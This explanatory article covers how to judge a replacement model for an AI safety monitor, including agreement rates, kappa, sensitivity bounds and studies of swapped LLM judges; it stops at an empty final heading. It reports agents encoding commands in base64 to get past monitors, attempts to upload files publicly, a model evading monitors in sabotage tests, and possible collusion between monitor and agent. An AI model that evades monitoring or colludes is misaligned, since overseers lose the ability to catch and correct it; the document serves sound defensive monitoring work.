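# Replacing the model behind an AI safety monitor: how to judge whether the successor is acceptable

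## What a safety monitor does and what changes when its model is replaced

An AI safety monitor is a model that reads another AI system's actions or outputs and decides which to flag for blocking or human review. Companies use them on chatbots and, increasingly, on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Agents take far more steps than people could read, so the monitor reads them and people review the small share it flags. Most safety monitors are LLM judges, which are large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that score or classify text according to written instructions.

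A monitor rarely runs on the same model for long, because newer and cheaper ones keep appearing and its operator has to decide whether to switch. The monitor now in use is the incumbent, and the same monitor running on a new model is the successor. The two will disagree on some cases, and it is hard to tell which disagreements matter. The operator could require the successor to agree with the incumbent almost everywhere. A stricter operator could forbid it to clear anything the incumbent flagged. Or the operator could count missed dangers and false alarms separately, weight each by its seriousness, and accept a successor that is worse than the incumbent by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The same model can be acceptable under one of these criteria and unacceptable under another.

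### What the monitor reads and what follows a flag

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding agent traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the agent's users and developers want. The monitor then was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It received the full record of each session, including what the agent had seen, the commands it had run, and its chain of thought, the notes that a reasoning model writes before it acts. A human reviewer received the more severe cases within 30 minutes. The monitoring found agents that encoded commands in base64, a scheme for rewriting data as plain characters, to get past monitors, and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had at that point found no real instance of sabotage or scheming.

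What a monitor can catch depends heavily on how much of the agent's record it reads. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a test of this with an older model, GPT-5 Thinking, as the monitor. The monitor read either the agent's chain of thought alone, its actions and final outputs alone, or everything the agent had written. Monitors that read the chain of thought, with or without the rest, were substantially more informative than monitors limited to actions and final outputs. So when an operator compares an incumbent with a successor, both need the same record. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the new model with the effect of giving it more to read.

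The internal system has grown since March. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published at the end of October, describes it in layers. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that work on a model's internal signals instead of its text. The next layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human response. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, a parallel system now also covers all external use of Astra in which the model can operate tools, at "significant compute cost".

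When a monitor has several layers, replacing the model in one layer can affect the later ones. If an early layer decides which cases go on to the next, a case it wrongly clears never reaches the more careful layers or the people behind them. A case it wrongly flags does less harm because a later layer may still dismiss it, though reviewing it takes extra work.

The effect of a flag also depends on when the monitor runs. Some monitors check an action before it takes effect and can block it, as a classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does. If such a monitor misses a dangerous action, the action goes ahead, and if it raises a false alarm, it interrupts legitimate work while the user waits. Other monitors read the record afterwards. The command has already run by the time a reviewer opens the case, so a flag can only help limit the damage or prevent a repetition, and a false alarm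 takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time.

### From a severity score to a verdict

A monitor's verdict is its decision to flag or clear a single case. The monitor can give this verdict directly, or it can first give the case a severity score, say from 0 to 10, which is converted to a verdict using a threshold set by the operator. With a threshold of 7, cases that score 7 or more are flagged and the rest are cleared.

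Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the operator lowers it from 7 to 5, a reviewer also sees the dangerous cases that scored 5 or 6, along with all the harmless cases that got those scores. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the model scores every dangerous case above every harmless one.

Replacing the model changes the scoring but leaves the written instructions, the record, the threshold and the follow-up to a flag in place. Different changes in scoring can look identical in a list of flipped verdicts. Suppose the threshold is 7 and the successor scores every case exactly one point lower than the incumbent did. Cases that used to score 7 now score 6 and are no longer flagged, but the successor still ranks all cases in the same order, so lowering the threshold to 6 restores every old verdict. Now suppose the successor ranks the cases differently,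 because it misses a kind of attack that the incumbent recognised or applies the word "dangerous" in the instructions more narrowly. Moving the threshold may recover some of the old flags, but it usually adds new ones on other cases. The operator therefore has to evaluate the new model together with its threshold, and keeping the old threshold is only one option.

### Why operators replace the model

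Many operators call the model over the network from its provider and have no copy of their own, so when the provider retires it, they have to move the monitor to another model or shut it down. A model can also change while its name stays the same. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ slightly from the figures published at launch. For a safety monitor, such an update is a small replacement that the operator did not choose.

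Operators also replace a monitor's model for price and speed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a capable lower-cost option; and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. Providers usually charge per million tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one, with separate rates for text the model reads and text it writes. *GPT 5.6 The System Card*, a commentary on the release, gives these rates as $5 and $30 for Sol, $2.50 and $15 for Terra, and $1 and $6 for Luna. A monitor that reads 20,000 tokens per case and writes 500 would cost about $1,150 for 10,000 cases on Sol and $230 on Luna. Savings of that size give operators a constant incentive to try the smaller model. Speed matters most where the monitor blocks actions, because the agent has to wait for the verdict.

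Operators who want a more capable monitor have a reason to choose a larger model. This need not cost more, since GPT-5.6 Sol launched at the same rates as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The monitored agents also improve, which can make an unchanged monitor less effective. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers asked Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in its other evaluations Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Still, the results give operators a reason to want a stronger monitor even when the current one works as well as it ever did.

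Upgrading a monitor may make it the same model as the agent it watches. If that model were scheming, it might not report itself. OpenAI accepts that this kind of collusion needs watching and measuring, and it runs several monitors over each session, some of them on older models.

### Measuring a monitor's errors

The number of flags depends on the agent as well as the monitor, so it can't show on its own whether a successor monitor is better or worse. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. The company takes this as a sign of a better-behaved agent. If the monitor had changed at the same time, a laxer monitor could have produced the same drop. To compare two monitors, the operator therefore runs both on the same recorded cases.

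The operator also needs to know which of those cases are dangerous. The reference label for each case is the best available judgement of whether it is dangerous, made independently of both monitors. If the labels were copied from the incumbent, the incumbent would always be scored as correct, and every disagreement would count as the successor's mistake.

With reference labels in hand, two rates describe a monitor:

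- **Sensitivity** is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.

Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity the true positive rate, and often report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Describing a monitor takes both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, because a monitor can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing.

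Both rates are accurate only if the labels are. In the monitoring tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI saw scores fall on a group of tasks about scheming, and its staff reviewed the apparent errors by hand. In many of the apparent false alarms, the monitor had flagged broadly suspicious behaviour, while the program that graded the task counted only one specific failure. Some of the apparent misses were cases where the agent had attempted misconduct and then admitted it, which the grader counted as misconduct but the monitor did not flag. In a group of tasks about memory, the monitor flagged agents whose chain of thought used a planted hint, but the grader checked only whether the hint had biased the final answer. OpenAI concluded that much of the decline probably came from the monitor and grader applying different criteria, though it could not rule out some real errors. It withdrew both groups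 of tasks from future system cards until it could fix them. An operator who relied on those scores without checking the labels might have rejected a good monitor.

### Four kinds of changed verdict

When the model changes, most verdicts will normally stay as they were. The ones that flip can go in two directions. A loosened verdict is a case that the incumbent flagged and the successor clears. A tightened verdict is a case that the incumbent cleared and the successor flags. Both terms describe only the direction of the change, and an operator can count them without knowing whether any of the cases was dangerous. The reference label supplies the rest:

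| | Reference label: dangerous | Reference label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Loosened verdict** (flag becomes clear) | Lost catch: bad | Old false alarm cleared: good |
| **Tightened verdict** (clear becomes flag) | Gained catch: good | New false alarm: bad |

A looser verdict can therefore be better or worse than the old one. The monitor improves if the successor stops flagging a routine clean-up of temporary files. But if the successor also stops flagging an upload of passwords to a public website, the monitor misses something harmful that it used to catch.

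In an invented example, an operator has a log of 10,000 agent actions, of which the reference labels mark 200 as dangerous and 9,800 as harmless. Real traffic may well contain a far smaller share of dangerous actions, but 200 keeps the arithmetic easy. The incumbent flags 170 of the dangerous actions and raises 196 false alarms. The operator runs two candidate replacements, Successor A and Successor B, over the same log.

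**Invented counts for 10,000 logged actions**

| | Incumbent | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lost catches | – | 20 | 1 |
| Gained catches | – | 2 | 15 |
| **Dangerous actions caught (of 200)** | **170** | **152** | **184** |
| Dangerous actions missed | 30 | 48 | 16 |
| Old false alarms cleared | – | 20 | 60 |
| New false alarms | – | 8 | 224 |
| **False alarms (of 9,800)** | **196** | **184** | **360** |
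| Sensitivity | 85% | 76% | 92% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |

The totals follow from the changes. Successor A starts from the incumbent's 170 catches, loses 20 and gains 2, which leaves 152. Its false alarms go from 196 down by 20 and up by 8, to 184. For Successor B the same sums are 170 − 1 + 15 = 184 catches and 196 − 60 + 224 = 360 false alarms. (That 184 is both B's catches and A's false alarms is a coincidence.)

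The totals alone don't show all of these changes. B raises a net 164 more false alarms than the incumbent, but it also clears 60 harmless actions that the incumbent flagged, so users whose work the incumbent kept interrupting might find B an improvement. Reviewers would first notice the number of flagged actions. The incumbent sends them 366 from this log, while Successor A would send 336 and Successor B 544.

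## What raw agreement with the old monitor shows and what it hides

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which the old and new monitors give the same verdict. An operator can calculate it once both monitors have run on the same log.

### What agreement is good for

Reference labels take a lot of work, because a person may have to read a long agent session to produce one. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), a Google paper, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues call the disagreement between two versions of a classifier "churn" and point out that measuring it takes no labels. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) adds that two models can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. If an incumbent and a successor disagree on 3% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 3%, but the disagreement rate doesn't show which model makes the errors.

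Needless churn also confuses users, disrupts software that depends on the classifier, and makes an improvement harder to confirm. Cormier and colleagues compare two ways in which accuracy might rise from 90% to 91%. If the new version corrects 1% of cases and changes nothing else, every changed case is an improvement, and labelling ten of them is enough to show it. If it corrects 10% and introduces errors in another 9%, someone has to label almost 1,000 changed cases to be confident that it is better.

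High agreement also keeps monthly flag counts comparable across the switch. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares replacing a judge to changing a measuring instrument, after which the same facts may get different scores. But if the two monitors disagree on 0.5% of cases, the switch can't change the share of flagged cases by more than half a percentage point.

Even a small shift in the share of events flagged can matter to the people who review them. *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* (Dadok, 2018) describes how the fraud-detection company Sift checks, before it launches a new model, whether the share of events above a customer's threshold will jump. If a review queue grows from 20% of traffic to 21%, reviewers have 5% more work, but growth from 0.5% to 1.5% triples their work.

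Comparing the old and new monitors' verdicts also exposes a broken prompt or a broken parser, the code that turns the monitor's reply into a verdict. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how open-source projects moved off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. In a hand-checked sample of 180 migrations, 14 involved a silent failure, in which the program kept running but no longer did its job. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 4.5% of the notes that developers attached to these code changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, a set of tests that would reveal such a fault.

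Parsers are fragile because they expect a fixed format. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that three of four judges always returned a readable verdict, while the fourth, a Gemini Flash model, returned malformed output on 153 of 735 combinations of item and rewritten instructions. In a small manual test, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found that some Claude versions added explanations when they should have returned only code, and one wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. If the operator's software treats an unreadable reply as unflagged, flags disappear without any error message. Counting unreadable replies separately is safer. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* gives its results both with such replies left out and with each treated as a changed verdict, and the true figure lies between the two.

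### Agreement in the example

Successor A changes 50 of the 10,000 verdicts, so its raw agreement with the incumbent is 99.5%. Successor B changes 300, so its agreement is 97.0%. An operator who went by agreement would choose A, but A misses 48 dangerous actions and B misses 16. B also raises 176 more false alarms than A. Whether catching 32 more dangerous actions is worth those extra false alarms depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the agreement figures don't show.

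Overall agreement mostly reflects the harmless actions, because they make up 98% of the log. On those, A matches the incumbent 99.7% of the time and B 97.1%. But on the 200 dangerous actions, where a miss does harm, B matches the incumbent more often than A does, 92% of the time compared with 89%. B differs from the incumbent on 16 of these actions, and in 15 of them B catches a dangerous action that the incumbent missed.

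A monitor that never flags anything would agree with the incumbent on all 9,634 actions that the incumbent clears. Its agreement rate would be 96.3%, less than a percentage point below B's. A faulty parser that turned every reply into a clear would produce the same rate, and the operator would find the fault only by noticing that the new monitor had repeated none of the incumbent's 366 flags.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) used an LLM judge to check whether AI-written data analyses described their own code faithfully, and compared the judge's labels with a human author's. The two matched on 102 of 105 responses, but the judge had approved all 105, including the three that the author found inaccurate. Zhang and Coston noticed this because they read the disagreements along with the percentage.

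The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with the same problem when a manufacturer compares a new medical test with an older one. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example of two new tests that each agree with the old test on 552 of 572 people, or 96.5%. One of them repeats 40 of the old test's 59 positive results, while the other repeats 40 of 41. The FDA therefore discourages reporting overall agreement alone and asks for both the share of old positives and the share of old negatives that the new test repeats.

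Measuring agreement separately for flags and clears shows the direction of the changes, but it would still lead the operator to choose A. Successor A repeats 326 of the incumbent's 366 flags (89.1%), while B repeats 305 (83.3%). A also repeats a larger share of the incumbent's clears. B scores worse on flags largely because it dropped 60 of the incumbent's false alarms, which was an improvement.

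### Agreement with a monitor that makes mistakes

Every comparison with the incumbent treats its verdicts as the standard. In the example, the incumbent is wrong 226 times, missing 30 dangerous actions and raising 196 false alarms. A perfect successor would change all 226 verdicts, so its raw agreement would be 97.7%, well below Successor A's 99.5%.

*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats changes that lead to a correct answer as desirable churn. The FDA's guidance includes a case where nearly all the churn is desirable. A new test and an old one disagree on 9 of 220 people, and the new test is right about 8 of them, but all 9 would count against the new test if it were judged by raw agreement.

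The verdicts that stay the same can be wrong too. In the FDA's example, the tests agree on 211 people and are both wrong about 7 of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that any oversight that relies on disagreement cannot detect such shared errors. Successor A and the incumbent miss the same 28 dangerous actions, and all 28 count towards A's 99.5% agreement. This is why *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* (Biswas, FDA, 2016) treats high agreement as meaningful only when the established test is known to perform acceptably.

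Labels don't solve the problem if the operator counts all errors alike. The incumbent is right on 97.7% of the log, while the monitor that never flags anything is right on 98.0%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from Meta that compared two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which violated a policy. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 violations, while the one with 85% missed 20.

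### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

Researchers who compare LLM judges often replace raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two judges would reach by chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with human labels on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge.

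The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two monitors would agree if each kept its overall flag rate but flagged cases at random. The incumbent flags 3.66% of the log and Successor A flags 3.36%. They would both flag a case with probability 0.0366 × 0.0336, or about 0.001, and both clear it with probability 0.9634 × 0.9664, or about 0.931. Chance agreement is therefore 0.932, and kappa for A is (0.995 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or 0.926 before rounding. Successor B flags 5.44%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.913 and a kappa of 0.655.

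| | Successor A | Successor B | Perfect monitor | Monitor that never flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Changed verdicts | 50 | 300 | 226 | 366 |
| Raw agreement | 99.5% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.926 | 0.655 | 0.590 | 0 |
| Dangerous actions missed (of 200) | 48 | 16 | 0 | 200 |

Kappa correctly gives a score of zero to the monitor that never flags, but it is more misleading than raw agreement about the other three. On a common verbal scale that *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses for LLM judges, A's agreement is "almost perfect" and B's is "substantial". The perfect monitor's would be only "moderate", the lowest of the three.

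Kappa has this flaw because it measures agreement with the incumbent, so a corrected error lowers it just as a new error does. Kappa is also the same whichever monitor replaces the other. An operator who replaced B with the present incumbent would lose 15 catches and gain one, and kappa would again be 0.655. The balance between loosened and tightened verdicts also has little effect on kappa. Successor A loosens 40 verdicts and tightens 10, for a kappa of 0.926. If it had loosened 10 and tightened 40, kappa would have been 0.932.

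Comparing the successor with reference labels instead of the incumbent removes the first of these faults, but kappa still combines missed violations and false alarms in one number. Biswas gives an example of two medical tests that both have a kappa of 0.45 against the true condition, although one detects 70% of the people who have it and the other 99%. Kappa can also fall to about zero when violations are rare, even if raw agreement is high. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of misconduct by coding agents, compared Gemini 3 Flash with human annotators and found a kappa of 0.85 for one category. For two categories with very few violations, kappa was −0.01 and −0.02 despite high raw agreement, because of a few disagreements on those violations. Since dangerous actions are rare in most logs, an operator can't tell from a low kappa alone whether the successor is bad.

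### How much agreement can guarantee

Raw agreement limits how much worse the successor can be. If two models disagree on a share r of cases, their overall error rates can't differ by more than r. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which uses unlabelled disagreement to help certify model updates, traces such bounds to work from 2005. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) proposes using such a bound to guarantee that a replacement causes no large drop in performance. But an overall error rate can hide a large drop in detection of the rare dangerous cases, so a monitor needs a bound on sensitivity.

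Take a log of N cases, of which a share p is dangerous. The monitors disagree on rN cases, and pN cases are dangerous. Every lost catch is a changed verdict, so there can be at most rN lost catches. Sensitivity can therefore fall by at most

rN / pN = r / p

For Successor A, r is 0.5% and p is 2%, so sensitivity could fall by as much as 25 percentage points, from 85% to 60%, if all 50 changed verdicts were cases that the old monitor correctly flagged and A missed. The actual fall is 9 points. For Successor B, the bound is 150 points, which is too large to rule out any fall, and sensitivity rises by 7 points.

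The operator can lower the bound without labels by counting only loosened verdicts, since a tightened verdict can't be a lost catch. A has 40 loosened verdicts and B has 61, so the catch rate can fall by at most 20 points with A and 30.5 with B. B's bound is still higher, even though B catches more.

Agreement is enough on its own when the share of changed verdicts is far below the share of dangerous cases multiplied by the loss of sensitivity the operator will tolerate. If the operator will accept a loss of 2 percentage points and 2% of cases are dangerous, fewer than four verdicts in 10,000 can change. If only one case in 1,000 is dangerous, the limit is one changed verdict in 50,000.

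There are two reasons to stay far below the limit. First, a sample gives only an estimate of r. If four verdicts in 10,000 changed, the true rate could easily be twice as high, and even if none changed, it could still be about 0.03%. Second, the operator has to estimate p, which takes at least some labels, and overestimating it makes the successor look safer than it is.

Some incumbents could not meet such a limit even when compared with themselves. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which LLM judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Running the incumbent twice on the same log shows how often its verdicts change without a new model. If 1% of them change, no successor can meet a limit of 0.04%. A highly repeatable model moved unchanged to a new server may be able to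 meet it. Successor A changed one verdict in 200, which is more than twelve times the limit.

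## What experiments found when the model behind an LLM judge was swapped

Several research groups have swapped the model behind an LLM judge while keeping its instructions and test cases the same. Their judges grade quality by scoring research proposals, marking essays, picking the better of two chatbot answers or rating how well a document answers a search query. None was a safety monitor looking for rare dangerous actions, so the size of the shifts in their results doesn't predict how much a monitor's results would shift. But monitors run on the same kinds of model and also turn scores into verdicts, so they can go wrong in the same ways.

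### Newer judges are not reliably stricter

Teams that replace a judge often plan for the new one to be harsher. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang tested this assumption on three pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. The pairs were Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. The models scored research proposals from a fixed set of 348, based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. Of these, 48 were anchors, a test set of 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 unselected ones. The other 300 formed the pool, which represented a judge's everyday work. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study, fixing the analysis for each stage before any judge produced scores for that stage.

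The experiments later included two pairs of models that companies serve over the network: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek V4's flash tier and its more capable pro tier, with the swap going from flash to pro.

**Change in the average score, in standard deviations**

| Swap | On the anchors | On the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter |
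| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |
| DeepSeek V4 flash → pro | 0.42 more lenient | no data |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations is noticeable but much smaller than the usual difference between proposals. The Gemma result is weak because its shift on the anchors was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and its shift on the pool could be zero. The GPT and DeepSeek results are descriptive, because a provider can alter a model without changing its name.

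The direction of the shift also depends on what is being judged. When the open-weight models reviewed 48 pieces of code, half with a planted bug, the Qwen swap produced no clear shift, while the Mistral swap made the judge more lenient by 0.79 standard deviations.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found the same mixture in the marking of 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.5 raised the average mark by 45 points, and replacing 4.5 with 4.6 lowered it by 133. Of the other three swaps, one raised the average by 125 points and two lowered it, by 19 and 71. All five shifts were larger than chance would explain.

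Some swaps make a judge much stricter. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of scientific papers. The later Opus's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower on 183 submissions, and the later Gemini's was 53 points lower on 60. No paper went from rejection to acceptance, and rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. The Qwen and DeepSeek swaps show that not every upgrade makes a judge stricter.

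If a monitor keeps the same threshold, it will flag less with a more lenient successor model and more with a stricter one. An operator can't tell from the successor's release date which to expect.

### Newer judges are not reliably more accurate

A stricter or more lenient judge may be more or less accurate, and only a comparison with correct answers can show which. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) made this comparison for two kinds of upgrade, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. In three of the four datasets, the judge had to choose the better of two answers: LLMBar, with 419 deliberately tricky pairs, PandaLM, with 894 pairs, and a sample of 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena. The fourth has 200 technical answers that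 people graded on a three-level scale.

Yang and colleagues ran 18 McNemar's tests, each comparing one model with the next one up on the cases where exactly one of the two was right. At the usual 5% significance level, about one of the 18 would show a difference by chance alone, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B was significant, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3%, which is worse than guessing, to 61.7%.

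Larger Qwen3 models brought no steady improvement after that. On PandaLM, the 32B model scored 76.9% and the 1.7B model 77.9%. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine tests comparing them was significant, even before the correction. An operator therefore can't count on a gain from an upgrade, though the releases may still differ in quality, because a gain of two points on a few hundred pairs could easily go undetected. No judge came first on all four datasets, even when Yang and colleagues included two models from other families.

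The effect of a swap also depends on the judge's instructions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama as judges that graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. One set of instructions asked for a grade directly, while another had the judge first check whether the passage answered a list of questions. On queries from 2019, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut the share of grades that matched a human's from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct instructions, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with the question list.

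Yu and colleagues also counted the correct grades that each swap lost. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with the direct instructions raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. On 21.8% of passages, the newer model was right where the older one had been wrong, but on another 6.7% it was wrong where the older one had been right. Llama 3 had been right on only about 23% of passages, so that 6.7% was more than a quarter of its correct grades. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost correct grades on 28.0% of passages, nearly half of those that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. Small updates lost fewer. For example, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost correct grades on 2.3% of passages.

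### A shifted scale, a changed order and lost resolution

An average also can't show what kind of change has occurred. Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a case x with a simple model:

score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the case on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b raises or lowers every total by the same amount, and g converts the total into the judge's reported score. Nobody can observe these parts directly, but changes in them affect the scores in different ways.

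If only b changes, the scale has shifted. Every score moves in the same direction and the order of cases stays the same, so the operator can recalibrate by converting old scores to the new scale or moving the threshold. The Qwen swap mostly caused this kind of shift. The new version was more lenient towards weak, middling and strong proposals, by 0.23 to 0.41 standard deviations.

If w changes, some cases change order. A monitor might start to give more weight to how destructive an action is and less to whether the user had authorised it. Some actions would then rank as more severe than actions that used to rank above them, and no adjustment of the scale would restore the old order. Zhang and Yang advise scoring the old cases again with the new model, or keeping the old model.

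Replacing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 changed the order of the proposals' scores. Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they had rated highest. These changes largely cancelled out, so the average moved by only 0.11. They were also improvements, since the gap between sound and flawed anchors grew from 1.0 to 3.9 standard deviations, and Gemma 4 agreed with the reviewers about soundness more closely than the other five open-weight models did. A changed order makes old and new scores hard to compare, but the new order may be better.

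If g becomes nearly flat, the judge gives different cases the same score. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool a single score. Zhang and Yang advise against using such a judge, because no threshold can separate cases with the same score. A monitor with this fault would flag nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on which side of the threshold that score fell.

Reading the new Mistral's explanations would not have revealed the problem. Its replies had the right format, and it wrote a specific justification for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, which its predecessor had failed to do. The model went wrong when it turned its assessment into a score. Yu and colleagues saw something similar in Gemini Flash models that graded with the question list. In 18.3% of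 the correct grades lost in the swap, the newer model reasoned soundly and then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models under study, sorted the lost grades by cause, and the researchers checked only 50 of them by hand.

The fault also depended on the wording of the instructions. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 90% of the anchors the same score with the original wording, but 50% to 73% with a paraphrase, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. On the code reviews, the model spread its scores normally. So an operator who finds a collapse can try new wording before giving up on the model, but then has to test the new combination from the start.

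Changing a judge's instructions can change its scores even when the model stays the same. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (Zhu, ICLR 2026), ChatGPT scored the same eight Gemini outputs under three versions of the judge's instructions. The average scores were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. Eight outputs are too few to show how common such jumps are, but an operator who rewrites the instructions while replacing the model won't know which change caused a shift in scores.

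### Why recalibration repairs the average but not the single cases

To recalibrate, an operator has both models score the same anchors and fits a formula that predicts the new score from the old one:

new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

For a uniform drop of one point, γ is 1 and δ is −1. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends a similar adjustment for every new judge, so that its scores on a fixed anchor set have the same average and spread as the human scores. This makes average scores comparable across judges.

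The formula treats all cases with the same old score alike. Suppose the old monitor gave a 7 both to deleting temporary files and to uploading passwords, and the new one gives them 3 and 9. A formula that turns 7 into 6 matches the average of the new scores but is off by three points in each case. No formula that uses only the old score can get both right, because that score is the same for both.

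Zhang and Yang required in advance that a formula fitted on 24 anchors remove at least two thirds of the average shift on other proposals. The formula missed this target for both Qwen and Gemma. Gemma's result was partly due to the anchors, all of which Gemma 3 had scored between 6 and 8. Fitting on such a narrow range produced a γ of 2.5, which made the shift on other proposals far worse. Fitting on 80 proposals from the pool typically removed 81% of the average shift for Qwen, but only 25% for Gemma.

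Even when fitted to the whole pool, the formula removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals had moved. For Qwen, the shifts on individual proposals correlated only weakly between two runs (0.25), so much of the remaining variation was probably noise from run to run. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so most of the movement was real.

Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal also failed to bring their scores together. The gap shrank by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and general background with no bearing on the proposal's quality had at least as large an effect. Sharing the facts might have worked if the versions had differed only because the newer model knew more about the subject.

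In the essay study, recalibration cut total errors by more than half but made wrong passes much more common. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged by the human marks. After Sunkavalli corrected its average score using 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. An operator therefore has to check misses and false alarms separately after recalibrating a monitor.

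### Judges that learned from older outputs

In all these experiments the judged texts stayed the same, but the agents that a monitor watches also change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects judges in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They fine-tuned three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, by giving them extra training on examples of judging, so that they could tell correct from incorrect answers to maths problems and multiple-choice questions. Some versions were trained on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems on a single try, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

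On the maths problems, every judge trained on older answers was less accurate on newer ones. Training on newer answers improved accuracy on them in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The gain was small for judges that only imitated correct judgements, and largest for those that learned from pairs of correct and incorrect judgements.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the judges trained on newer answers could still grade the older ones. They lost little accuracy compared with judges trained on the older answers, and some did better. Continuing to train a judge on newer answers after it had trained on older ones took less compute than starting again, and for two of the three models it worked about as well on the newer answers.

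These results concern new training data for the same underlying model, so they don't show what happens when the model itself changes. The tasks also had known right answers, which most agent behaviour lacks. The results suggest that an operator should compare two monitors on recent records from the current agent as well as on older ones, because a fine-tuned monitor that looks good on older records may be weaker on recent ones.

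### A small audit before the switch

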